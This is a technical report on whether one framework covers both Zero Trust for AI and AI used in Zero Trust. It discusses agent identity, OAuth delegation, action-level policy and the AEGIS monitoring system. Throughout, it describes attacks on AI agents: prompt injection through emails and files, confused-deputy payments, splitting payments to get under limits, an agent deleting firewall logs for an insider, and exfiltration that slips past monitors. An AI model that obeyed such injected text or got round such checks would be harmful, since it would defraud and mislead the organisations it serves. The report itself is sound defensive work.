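# Zero Trust for AI and AI for Zero Trust: whether one framework covers both

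## Zero Trust, AI systems, and what a unified framework would be

Zero Trust is an approach to computer security in which an organisation trusts no user, device or program by default and checks each request for access anew. It replaces perimeter security, in which a firewall filters traffic entering a company's network and the machines inside accept most requests from one another. Governments now require their agencies to use Zero Trust, and security vendors sell many products under its name.

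An organisation can place its AI systems under Zero Trust rules, and it can also use AI to write, apply or enforce those rules. Many documents address one or the other. It is harder to say whether any single framework covers both, partly because people use the word "framework" for very different kinds of document, and partly because nobody has settled what covering both would require.

### Origins

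Companies built their security around the perimeter during the 1990s. But an attacker who gets past the firewall can move from machine to machine with little to stop him, which is called lateral movement. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) recounts how security chiefs at large corporations founded the Jericho Forum in 2003 to campaign against reliance on the perimeter, and kept it going until 2013. The eleven "commandments" that the Forum published in May 2007 include demands that individual systems and data be able to protect themselves, and that every device be able to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network. The US Department of Defense was working on a similar design, called "black core", at about the same time.

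The name "Zero Trust" came from John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. Forrester's own account, Balaouras's *Zero Trust security*, dates the name to 2009, while ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) gives the more usual date of 2010, when Kindervag's report came out. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) relied on the case of Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings had the clients' passwords and set up a laptop that let a criminal ring download credit reports automatically. He left the job in 2000, but the laptop kept working until 2002, and the US government estimated that about 30,000 identities were stolen. A firewall didn't stop the requests because they came with valid passwords, and nobody was checking whether the requests still made sense.

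Kindervag drew three rules from cases like this: secure all access wherever it comes from, give each user the least privilege the job needs, and inspect and log all traffic. Spencer and Pizio find little in these rules that was new to people who had followed the Jericho Forum, which Kindervag credits in a footnote. They think his reports succeeded because vendors knew how to sell the single idea of mistrust.

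### The definition, and one request

Later documents rely most on the definition in Rose, Borchert and colleagues' *Zero Trust Architecture*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2020 as Special Publication (SP) 800-207. They describe Zero Trust as a collection of ideas for minimising uncertainty when an organisation enforces accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request for access, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". The defender therefore assumes that an attacker is already inside. They write "minimising" because, as they state, nobody can eliminate the uncertainty. They also distinguish Zero Trust, the set of ideas, from a zero trust architecture, which is one organisation's plan for applying them.

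Rose and colleagues' model of access has few parts, all of which are present in an ordinary request. Suppose an employee in human resources opens the staff database from a company laptop. The subject is whoever or whatever asks for access, here the combination of the employee, the application and the laptop. The resource is the database. Software on the laptop intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy decision point, which decides whether to allow it. Within the policy decision point, a policy engine makes the decision and a policy administrator carries it out.

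The policy engine checks the request against the organisation's rules and its own records. It can use the employee's account and role, whether the laptop's operating system is patched, whether the request fits the employee's past behaviour, and the database's own requirements, such as a second login factor. A procedure called the trust algorithm uses this information to approve or deny the request. If the request is approved, the policy administrator sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database. The gateway and the software on the laptop together form the policy enforcement point, which lets the request through or blocks it. The channel closes when the employee finishes, the session times out, or the employee fails a renewed login check. To use the payroll system next, the employee needs a new approval through the same procedure.

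The implicit trust zone is the area behind the enforcement point, where everything is trusted on the basis of the last check. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and then move among the gates without another check until they board. An enforcement point cannot apply rules to anything beyond it, so the aim is to move it as close to the resource as possible and shrink the zone. In the example, a gateway in front of the staff database limits the zone to that database. Some older systems cannot work with their own gateway, so an organisation may put a single gateway in front of a whole data centre. The zone then covers the whole data centre, and the employee may be able to see systems they have no reason to see.

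None of this stops an intruder who has both the employee's credentials and the laptop. Rose and colleagues describe nearly the same case and concede that the intruder may still get into the employee database. Zero Trust limits the damage to what that employee could access, and behaviour checks may catch the intruder if the pattern of requests looks unusual.

They also set out seven tenets, which sort into three groups:

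- **What needs protection.** Every data source and computing service counts as a resource, and the organisation secures all communication, whether or not it stays on the company's own network.
- **How access works.** The organisation grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs. The rules take account of current conditions, such as the state of the device or the time of day. Checks come before access and continue during it.
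- **What the organisation has to know.** It monitors the condition of all its devices and software, and it collects as much information as it can about assets, traffic and requests in order to improve its rules.

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach, and exempt anonymous public services such as an open website. Their definition of Zero Trust refers to decisions on each request, but the third tenet grants access by the session and allows the check on the requester to have happened only "sometime recently". The difference is slight for an employee who looks up a few records, but larger for software that can take hundreds of actions in one session.

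### The parts of an AI system

In SP 800-207, Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human entities as subjects, which US standards call non-person entities. At least on paper, an AI system can therefore fit the model without any change to the definitions.

AI agents, in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools, raise the hardest questions. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The fullest government account of how to secure agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It describes an agent as a language model together with tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning process. These parts and the training data fit into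 the access model roughly as follows.

| Part | What it is | Place in the access model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The text or records from which developers build the model | Resource |
| Model | The resulting program, stored as a file of numerical weights | Resource, when someone queries, copies or alters it |
| Retrieved documents | Files, emails or web pages that the system fetches during a task and adds to the model's input | Resource, but the content also affects what the agent does next |
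| Memory | Notes that the system keeps from one task to another | Resource that the agent both reads and writes |
| Tools | Software that the model can call, such as a database query or a payment system | Resources |
| Agent | The working whole, which plans and acts | Subject |

Most of the right-hand column is unproblematic; the problem is the row for retrieved documents. The access model determines whether a subject may read a resource, but it doesn't represent how reading the resource affects the subject. Reading can affect a language model considerably, because the model receives both instructions and information as text.

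Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, causing the model to act against its user's or operator's wishes. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email whose hidden text gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

A confused deputy is a highly privileged program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. In the agencies' example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out every step.

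Prompt injection is one way to create a confused deputy, but not the only one. However the deputy is confused, every access check can still pass. The email agent's identity is genuine, and the operator did permit it to read the mailbox and perhaps to download files. A framework that verifies only identities and permissions would therefore not detect the misuse.

### Two directions

Here, "Zero Trust for AI" means applying Zero Trust rules to AI systems, their data and their actions. In the six agencies' example, an organisation gives every agent its own cryptographic identity, lists the agents in a registry, and refuses access to any agent or key not in the registry.

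In this report, "AI for Zero Trust" means making an AI system part of the control by using it to write policy, judge access requests, or detect or respond to misuse. Rose and colleagues gave an example in 2020. Much of the traffic on a company network is encrypted, so monitoring tools cannot read it, but they can see each message's source and destination. A machine learning system can use such data to classify traffic as valid or possibly malicious.

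Writers often discuss Zero Trust for AI and AI for Zero Trust together. *Preparing Zero Trust for AI Disruption*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends limiting what agents can reach and tracking what they do, then discusses AI that spots unusual behaviour or accounts with too many privileges. It adds that an organisation should not let AI become an unknown quantity inside its own security tools. The two subjects overlap here, because a program that sorts traffic or scores access requests is also an AI system, with training data that someone could corrupt and inputs that an attacker can shape. Sound rules for AI systems should presumably apply to this program too, and its errors could expose every other system.

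The Cloud Security Alliance's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Zero Trust Security* finds substantial guidance on both Zero Trust and AI security, but describes comprehensive frameworks for their intersection as still emerging.

### What people call a framework

At least five kinds of document go by the name, and they do different jobs.

Principles state what a good design should respect and leave the design to the reader. The Jericho Forum's commandments are principles, and so are the Zero Trust Commandments, a later standard from The Open Group. This industry consortium's Zero Trust working group still calls the Forum's work a cornerstone. The Forum also offered its commandments as a benchmark for assessing other standards and systems, but they are hard to use that way. One requires security mechanisms to be "pervasive, simple, scalable, and easy to manage", and two competent assessors could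 disagree about whether a system meets each of these criteria.

A reference architecture names the components of a system and shows how they connect. NIST's SP 800-207 is the standard example, although it also contains principles. NIST has supplemented it with an implementation guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), which shows the architecture working in actual products. The guide describes 19 example systems built with 24 collaborators, most of them technology companies.

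A maturity model is a scale of stages against which an organisation rates its progress. The best-known one for Zero Trust comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which divides the work into pillars. In *Part 2*, posted in August 2026, kmithilesh (2026), an employee of the security company Netskope, proposed adding a sixth pillar for AI, arguing that the existing ones can verify the identity of a person or application but cannot inspect what an autonomous agent is trying to do. This is a vendor's post and not evidence of what CISA intends, but it shows how a maturity model can go out of date. An organisation might reach the top stage on every pillar and still have no rating for its agents.

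A control catalogue lists specific safeguards, each with an identifier, for organisations to choose from. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, has hundreds. Because no organisation needs all of them, NIST also publishes baselines, which are standard selections, and control overlays, which adapt a selection to one kind of system. NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview* explains that a community can use an overlay to add, change or remove controls and to fill in the values the catalogue leaves open. An overlay may be stricter or more lenient than the baseline, according to NIST's glossary.

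NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project plans overlays for five uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST renamed the project in October, without changing its subject, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".

In NIST's usage, a profile selects and ranks the outcomes from a general framework that matter in a given setting. A profile might include the outcome that an organisation knows which AI systems it runs. An overlay would then list the controls that produce and maintain that inventory. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, NIST planned the AI overlays as implementation-focused guidelines after feedback from participants at a workshop on its AI security profile.

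SP 800-207 rules out a single framework in the sense of one set of tools, but tries to supply one in the sense of a shared way of describing the problem, and only the second sense matters for what follows. It states that no single product delivers Zero Trust, and that it is therefore "impossible to have a single protocol or framework" that takes an organisation there. That passage is about vendors whose products connect only through interfaces that one company controls. The same appendix criticises the industry's lack of agreed terms and offers the document's own components and tenets as the base for a common conceptual framework.

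### Five tests

No standards body has defined a unified framework for Zero Trust and AI. The five tests below are this report's own, and a framework counts as unified if it passes all of them.

1. It covers both directions, Zero Trust for AI and AI for Zero Trust.
2. It states both in one vocabulary of subjects, resources and policy.
3. It says which rules bind an AI system that itself takes part in access decisions.
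4. It reaches data, models, retrieved content and actions as well as login.
5. An assessor can check whether an organisation meets its requirements.

Test 1 is easy to apply and excludes many documents. To pass, a document needs requirements or design guidance in both directions. A sentence noting that AI may help defenders is not enough.

Test 2 is whether a reader can apply a rule from one half of the framework to the other. Rules about agents, for example, are difficult to transfer. In SP 800-207 a device agent is the software on an employee's laptop that forwards requests, whereas in the six agencies' guidance an agent is a language model with tools, so "all agents must authenticate" means something quite different in each. AI security also has its own terminology. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft of 9 November (Hamin, 2026), sets out a common language for attacks on AI systems,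 arranged by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST is taking comments on it until 18 December (NIST, 2026). It is a reasonable way to classify attacks, but it does not identify who is requesting access to what. A unified framework could use these terms for threats as long as it also specified where each threat falls in the access model, for instance whether a poisoned training set is a compromised resource, a compromised subject, or first one and then the other.

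Test 3 concerns an AI system that is part of a security control. Rose and colleagues warned as early as 2020 that an attacker might trick software that administers a Zero Trust system. A framework passes if it states what the AI system may decide alone, what it may change, and which checks apply to it. The framework could set stricter rules for the AI system than for other subjects, or clearly forbid AI to make final decisions, and still pass.

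Test 4 follows from prompt injection and confused deputy attacks, where the logins are valid and the harm comes from content or from the agent's later actions. It also covers the earlier stages of a system's life. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), which proposes a reference architecture, finds that existing cybersecurity frameworks give limited guidance on training data pipelines and on the supply chains through which organisations obtain models.

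Two recommendations from the six agencies illustrate test 5. The first is to refuse any agent or key that is missing from the registry, which an assessor can check by presenting an unregistered key. The second is that agents should consider how trustworthy a data source is when they make decisions. This is sensible advice, but it does not specify what an assessor should examine or what result would count as failure. Most long documents contain both kinds of statement, so the verdict must depend on whether the central requirements can be checked.

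One objection to tests 4 and 5 is that they measure quality more than unity. A short statement of principles could treat both directions as one problem, in one set of terms, and still fail test 5. The objection has some merit, and it is a reason to record the result of each test as well as the overall verdict. But both tests still matter because an organisation has to apply the framework it adopts, and a unified framework that doesn't cover retrieved content, or that nobody can check, would be of little help.

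The record has a separate entry for who issued a document and whether it binds anyone, because a document's authority does not determine whether compliance with it can be checked. Borchert and colleagues reserve "shall" for requirements that a user must follow strictly to conform, yet their guide is voluntary and has no statutory force. NIST likewise tells organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions in its AI overlays as they find useful. By contrast, a US executive order of May 2021 required the heads of federal agencies to produce a plan for Zero Trust within 60 days, but did not define what an assessor would later accept as complete.

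### Two hard cases

A single document could have one chapter on giving an organisation's AI agents identities and permissions and screening what they read, and another on using machine learning to score access requests. Both chapters could be thorough and full of checkable requirements, yet never mention each other. Such a document would pass tests 1, 4 and 5. Whether it passed test 2 would depend on the wording, but it would probably fail, because the first chapter would refer to subjects and permissions and the second to scores and alerts. It would certainly fail test 3, because the scoring system is an AI system that reads data an attacker can influence, and the document wouldn't specify whether the rules on identity and screening apply to it. An organisation could meet every requirement and still leave its most powerful AI system outside those rules, so the document would contain two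 separate frameworks rather than a unified one.

A set of documents joined only by cross-references is closer to what exists. The six agencies, for example, advise organisations to harmonise their controls for agents with NIST's Zero Trust guidance, and NIST plans to draw on several of its other publications in the AI overlays. Even if the documents together cover both directions, reach data and actions, and contain requirements that an assessor can check, the set fails test 2 if "agent" or "policy" changes meaning from one document to another, because cross-references do not reconcile different definitions. Test 3 depends on whether the documents contain the rule. The set fails if the document on access decisions refers the reader to the document on AI systems, and that document does not cover AI systems that make access decisions.

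A set of documents would still count as a unified framework if one of them, perhaps only a few pages long, defined the shared terms, specified which document prevails when two conflict, and explicitly applied the rules for AI systems to the AI that helps enforce them.

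## Giving AI agents identities and permissions

SP 800-207 allows software to be a subject, so an organisation can treat an AI agent much as it treats an employee, by giving it an identity, limiting what it may do and checking its requests. But an agent usually acts for somebody. When it requests permission to pay an invoice, the policy decision point has to establish which program sent the request, whose authority it is using, and whether that authority covers the payment.

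Suppose a company has an agent that reads suppliers' emails, looks up their contracts and is allowed to pay invoices of up to $5,000. Ana, an accounts clerk, starts it each morning to work through the new invoices.

### From identity to payment

The payment agent first needs its own identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) classifies an agent as a workload, the usual term for a program running on a server, so that existing methods of identifying workloads apply to it. The paper was drafted for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and an IETF working group has since adopted the draft and continues it under a new name. The draft requires each agent to have exactly one identifier and a credential that cryptographically proves the agent controls that identifier. It rejects static API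 keys, the long-lived secret strings that many programs use to call online services, because anyone who copies a key can use it and the key doesn't identify the caller.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely deployed standard for such identities. An administrator registers the payment agent in advance, with conditions such as the servers it may run on and the operating-system account it uses. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, a program that implements the standard, checks those conditions. A helper program on each server first proves to a central service which machine it is on, for instance with an identity document from the cloud provider. When the payment agent asks for its identity, the helper asks the operating system which process is calling and compares the answer with the registration. If they match, the payment agent receives a certificate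 and a private key, and nobody has to store a password in its configuration. (The documentation calls the helper an "agent" too, which makes a third meaning of the word, after NIST's device agent and the AI kind.)

The certificate is short-lived because, as CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* points out, anyone who steals its key can impersonate the workload until the certificate expires. SPIFFE can also issue an identity as a token, but the project recommends certificates where possible because an attacker who intercepts a token can reuse it.

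The company now knows which program is calling, but not that the program is working for Ana. OAuth, the common standard for letting one service act for a user at another without the user's password, has an extension for this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program sends an authorisation server two tokens, one for the user and one for itself, and the server validates both. Ana's token can include a `may_act` field, which lists who is allowed to act for her. If the payment agent is listed and the company's policy allows it, the server issues a new token that identifies both Ana and the agent.

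Jones and colleagues advise restraint in what the program asks for, because a token carries every requested permission at every service it is addressed to. One token for email, contracts and payments together would be broader than any single step needs, so the payment agent should get a separate token for each service. The one for payments might contain these fields:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
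| --- | --- | --- |
| `sub` (subject) | Ana | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` (actor) | The payment agent | The program that is using it |
| `aud` (audience) | The payment system | Other services reject the token |
| `scope` | `pay-invoice` | The kind of action allowed |
| `authorization_details` | $5,000 per invoice, $20,000 for the whole task, registered suppliers only | Limits on that action |
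| `task` | Invoices received on 4 December | The job that Ana started |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | Fingerprint of the agent's key | A thief who has only the token cannot use it |
| `exp` (expiry) | Ten minutes after issue | Limits the damage if something goes wrong |

The `task` field is the company's own addition. The dollar limits need their own field because a scope is just a list of words separated by spaces. They can go in another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which carries structured details, as *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes. Even the meaning of the user and agent fields isn't fully settled. The *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft from April 2026, tries to standardize it because current systems represent the actor inconsistently and fall back on proprietary conventions. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes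 passing both identities along when one internal service calls the next.

Kasselman and colleagues say the language model must not have access to credentials, so that no injected instruction can make it reveal them. The model only proposes an action, such as paying $3,200 on invoice 1182, and the program around it attaches the token and sends the request.

A gateway in front of each service acts as the policy enforcement point and passes the request to the policy decision point. The decision point's rules are attribute-based, so they depend on facts about the subject, the resource, the action and the circumstances. The alternative is to attach permissions to roles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a hospital role that permits reading patient records but cannot distinguish a doctor reading her own ward's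 records from the same doctor reading everyone's. An "accounts payable" role would have the same weakness, since it could allow payments but not restrict which ones. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines an agent identity project for which NIST is considering an attribute-based standard.

For the payment agent, the rules could be as follows.

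| Step | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Obtain an identity | The server and the process match the registration |
| Obtain a token | Ana's token permits this agent to act for her, and the agent asks for no more than she has |
| Read an email | The message is in the suppliers' mailbox, and the agent only reads it |
| Look up a contract | The contract belongs to the supplier on the invoice |
| Pay an invoice | The supplier and bank account match the company's own records, the amount agrees with the contract, the invoice is unpaid, and the payment is within both limits |

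The agent proposes to pay Northfield Paper $3,200. The supplier, account and contract match, and the task's total so far is $6,100, so the decision point approves the payment and the gateway lets it through. The agent then proposes to pay a haulage firm $7,400. Everything matches except the amount, so the decision point refuses the payment. The agent might then try two payments of $3,700. A limit on each payment would allow both, so the rule has to add up everything paid on one invoice.

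The refused payment could still go ahead if a person approves it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority for a task, from an approval, in which a person explicitly confirms a sensitive operation or extends the grant. A manager could approve only the $7,400 payment and leave the agent's limit at $5,000. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an existing OAuth method that would suit this, in which the identity provider sends a prompt to the person's registered phone and issues the token only after they agree.

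For both requests, the log records Ana, the payment agent, the task, the proposed payment and the rule that decided it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) shows that Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many servers, already lets an agent make a request under the user's permissions and records both identities in the audit log. The paper also recommends that a tool allow only what the user and the agent are both permitted to do. If a junior clerk with a $1,000 limit starts the payment agent, the agent can pay no more than $1,000. This blocks the simplest confused deputy attacks, which come from the agent's own user.

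All of this depends on checking every call. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a customer support agent obtains its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on them. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component then uses the agent to reach sensitive account functions and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies therefore recommend a central decision point for each request and a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Neither SPIFFE nor token exchange provides this alone. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), they tie an identity to a workload or token, not to each message or the amounts in it. *aiAuthZ* proposes a system that authenticates every tool call against the person who most recently authorised the session.

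### The user's login, a service account, or delegation

Many organisations will be tempted by a simpler approach, either letting the agent log in as Ana or giving it a permanent account with whatever permissions it needs.

| Design | What the payment agent can do | What the log shows | What a sub-agent gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's login | Everything Ana can do | Ana | The same login |
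| Standing service account | Everything any of its users might need | The agent | The same account, or another one like it |
| Delegated authority | What Ana granted for this task | Ana and the agent | A smaller grant, if the system enforces it |

Jones and colleagues call using Ana's login impersonation, because the payment system can't distinguish the agent from Ana. If she can change suppliers' bank details or read staff expenses, so can the agent, although it needs neither permission to pay invoices. An authorisation server can narrow the agent's access by issuing a token in Ana's name that has a limited scope or works only once. That would restore least privilege but not accountability. If a payment is wrong, the company still can't tell from the log whether Ana made it, and Ana can't show that she didn't.

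A service account at least separates the agent from the people who use it. But according to Darapaneni and colleagues, a developer usually creates the account, embeds a long-lived credential in a configuration file, and gives it standing permissions that nobody reviews. The permissions also have to cover every task for every user, so anybody who can instruct the agent can use them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example in which an update agent has broad write access to the company's computers. An insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group. A log that shows only the agent won't help much in identifying the insider. A standing identity is more reasonable for a job that no user starts, such as a nightly check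 for duplicate invoices, and even then it can use a short-lived certificate.

Delegation does best on both counts as long as there is only one agent. But suppose the payment agent creates a sub-agent to read attachments. Token exchange can record this chain in a new token, with Ana as the subject, the sub-agent as the current actor, and the payment agent nested inside as the previous actor. Jones and colleagues specify that previous actors are for information only and that a service must ignore them when it decides on access. The service therefore evaluates the sub-agent's request based on Ana's authority and the sub-agent's own identity. The token format does not guarantee that the sub-agent received less authority than the payment agent had.

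*Bounded Agents* (2026) argues more generally that recording a chain of delegation does not narrow the authority passed along it. Authority should shrink at each step, from user to agent to sub-agent to tool, but no part of the infrastructure in standard OAuth calculates the reduction. *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes tokens that enforce this reduction. An agent can create a token for another agent only by narrowing its own, and a request that would widen the authority counts as malformed. Each delegator signs its step. The verifier works from the last token back to the first, checking every signature, every reduction and whether any token has been revoked, without relying on earlier results.

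*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar result by limiting the chain to the permissions that all its agents share. If the payment agent can read email, look up contracts and pay, and the attachment reader can only read email, then the chain can only read email. An attacker with full control of the attachment reader still can't pay anybody. The log records the chain, the permissions at each step and where the sub-agent exceeded them.

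A company can put further conditions on delegation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists an expiry time, a limit on the number of agents it can pass through, and a requirement that several people authorise it. For the payment agent, one further step of read-only delegation would probably be enough.

Taking authority back is harder. Suppose Ana leaves the company at 10:02 and the agent's token expires at 10:10. Jones and colleagues state that a token exchange does not tightly link the new token to the old one, and that revoking the old one does not necessarily revoke the new one. Unless the company has added its own way to pass on the revocation, the agent can keep making payments for eight minutes. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes between the most that an agent was ever granted and what it may exercise now. If monitoring finds something suspicious about the payment agent, the company may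 want to suspend its sub-agents at once, even though their original grants are unchanged and no one has formally revoked a credential.

A record of delegation shows who authorised the chain and which agent made the payment, but it may not show which agent caused an error. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve a wrong payment. Investigators cannot establish which one caused the error because each agent made only part of the decision. Correct identities in the log would narrow the search but would not identify the agent responsible.

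### Moving the check from access to action

Darapaneni and colleagues argue that even careful access control checks the wrong thing about agents. Their example is a procurement agent at a manufacturer that reads inventory, compares quotes and places orders of up to 50,000 rupees. It places forty bad orders, following an instruction that came from a vendor's catalogue page, not from the buyer. Yet its identity is valid, its role permits the orders, it is working within business hours, and its risk score is normal.

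They propose to move the enforcement point to the tool call, and to give the decision point information that an ordinary access request doesn't include:

- whether the agent may take this kind of action with this tool
- where the instruction came from: the user, the developer's standing instructions, or text that the agent retrieved
- how much the action is worth and whether anyone can undo it
- where any outgoing data will go
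- how many steps the agent has taken and how much it has spent on the task

The decision point also records every decision, along with the model version, the sources the agent retrieved and the permission it used. It can allow a request, deny it, or, as a third option, send it to a person for review.

Darapaneni and colleagues wrote the policy as code, and it passes all 12 cases in their test program. The tests show that the rules behave as intended, but not that they stop real attacks. They then evaluated seven kinds of action at six amounts, once with an instruction from the user and once with an instruction from retrieved text. Of the 84 combinations, the policy allows 7, sends 42 to review and denies 35. The count of 7 doesn't quite match their description of the results. They say the policy allows reads and drafts at any amount when the user asks for them, and those two kinds of action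 at six amounts would already make 12 allowed combinations. Either way, the policy lets the agent do fairly little on its own.

The policy would stop the payment agent from doing its job as described. Payments are irreversible, so the policy sends every one to review, even a $50 payment that Ana explicitly requested. At 200 invoices a day and two minutes per review, somebody would spend more than six and a half hours a day approving payments. The time software takes to evaluate the rules is probably negligible by comparison. The company could relax the rule for payments below $5,000, or make small payments reversible by holding them for a day before the money leaves. Darapaneni and colleagues accept that their policy creates review queues, and would set the thresholds by weighing the expected harm against the burden of review.

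The company must also write a policy that specifies, for every tool, which kind of action it performs, whether the action is reversible, how to measure its value and where the tool may send data. Darapaneni and colleagues want a governance council rather than a developer to own the thresholds, which is sensible but slows each change. Rules on suppliers and contracts also need to be kept up to date, because an outdated register causes legitimate invoices to be refused.

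The rule on where instructions come from is the most original part, but the payment agent shows that it's difficult to apply. Ana has told the agent to pay valid invoices, but a supplier's email contains the amount, the due date and the request for payment. If the policy treats the email as the source of the instruction, it denies every payment. If it treats Ana as the source, every payment in the task has a trusted origin, including one that an attacker has manipulated, so the rule gives little protection. A workable version would need to separate Ana's instruction from the details in the email and check those details against the company's own records.

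Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge four other limits. The software that runs the agent has to label the origin of instructions accurately, and an attacker might corrupt that software. The policy applies to each action separately, so it can miss a harmful series of permitted actions, such as adding a supplier and then paying it. Reviewers may approve actions out of habit. And no standard yet lets one organisation's policy engine verify the authority of another organisation's agent.

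Action control is arguably best understood as an extension of Zero Trust, with new inputs and a third possible answer. Attribute-based rules already take the action into account, and under SP 800-207 a payment function is a resource with a gateway in front of it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* uses "access control" to mean much the same thing as action control. Its version covers the effects an agent may produce and requires separate decisions for reading a record, sending it to an outside processor and sharing a draft. This overlap is encouraging for a unified framework, because rules about what agents do can use the same vocabulary of subjects, resources and policy as rules about who gets in.

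### Attested agents on supercomputers

Giving agents their own identities and permissions is difficult on supercomputers, because an agent there typically inherits its user's full login access. In November 2026, Li, Niu and colleagues built and tested AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that monitors what an agent does and compares it with a signed description of what its task requires (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026).

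The threat they consider is an authorised agent that an attacker has hijacked. The attacker can plant text where the agent will read it, but doesn't control the operating system, the job scheduler, the monitoring software or the company that provides the model. A researcher's account often covers several projects, so an agent that is analysing data for one project can also read data from the others. The agent can also send stolen data out through the encrypted connection to its language model, because the site has to allow that connection and cannot inspect it.

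Li and colleagues implemented four attacks:

- The attacker hides instructions in a data file on shared storage.
- The attacker's job runs on the same machine as the agent and leaves text in a shared temporary folder.
- A compromised tool returns instructions along with its results.
- One hijacked agent leaves data in a shared location, and another collects it and sends it out.

Each agent starts with a profile that lists the files it may open, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, the time and memory it may use, and the data it may move between projects. A user can write the profile or choose a template, or a language model can derive one from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job number so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

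A small program in the operating system's kernel then records the files the agent opens, the amount of data it reads and writes, its network connections and the programs it starts. Every second, AEGIS signs this record and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also raises an alert if one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts it off from shared storage, suspends the job, or ends the job and revokes the credentials.

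The researchers ran the monitoring and verification software on one real machine with 256 processor cores and carried out each attack three times. AEGIS detected all 12 attempts, after a median of about half a second. This delay follows from the test design, because they launched each attack halfway through a one-second interval. Detection took 50 milliseconds with an interval of a tenth of a second, and five seconds with an interval of ten seconds. The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time at the one-second setting. Recording slowed programs more. Programs that only opened files took 24% longer, and programs that only read them took 28% longer. Li and colleagues regard these as worst cases, because real programs do other work as well.

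They made the remaining measurements in a controlled test program that uses the same rules and attacks.

| Defence | Attacks detected, out of four |
| --- | --- |
| AEGIS with every check switched on | 4 |
| AEGIS without any one of its four specialised checks | 3 |
| AEGIS with rules on file locations only | 0 |
| Network data-loss prevention | 2 |
| File auditing | 2 |
| Strict sandboxing | 2 |
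| Behaviour analysis of each agent separately | 0 |

AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows totaling 42 actions. In a simulation of 500 agents, it slowed the work by about 4%.

These results show that the mechanism works and has low enough overhead to run, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker. The team that wrote the rules also wrote the four attacks, and no attacker tried to adapt to a profile. In the controlled tests, AEGIS caught the compromised tool only with the help of an optional layer, off by default, that looks for known patterns of injected text. Li and colleagues object to pattern matching elsewhere because attackers can disguise their text. Zero alarms in 42 harmless actions is also consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 7%, if those actions are a fair sample, and that rate would be a nuisance for agents that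 take hundreds of actions.

Between 50 and 519 bytes of stolen data left the machine before detection, but this reflects how little the staged attacks tried to send. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry about 60 megabytes in half a second, and stopping the job after detection takes more time. The attack through shared storage was also fairly conspicuous, because the agent opened a forbidden file and contacted an unapproved address. An agent that read only permitted files and sent small amounts of data over the approved connection to its model might break no rules.

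Li and colleagues concede much of this. Their guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and they recommend that people review profiles where the stakes are high. AEGIS detects violations after they begin instead of preventing them. It depends on the kernel, the monitoring software and the scheduler being trustworthy, and its single verifier isn't yet suitable for systems with thousands of machines.

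### What attestation proves

Attestation usually means cryptographic proof of which code or configuration is running. The check SPIRE makes before issuing an identity is often weaker. It can establish that a process runs on a particular machine, under a particular account and from a particular location on disk. If the registration requires only those conditions, someone who replaces the payment agent's program with another in the same location will get the same certificate.

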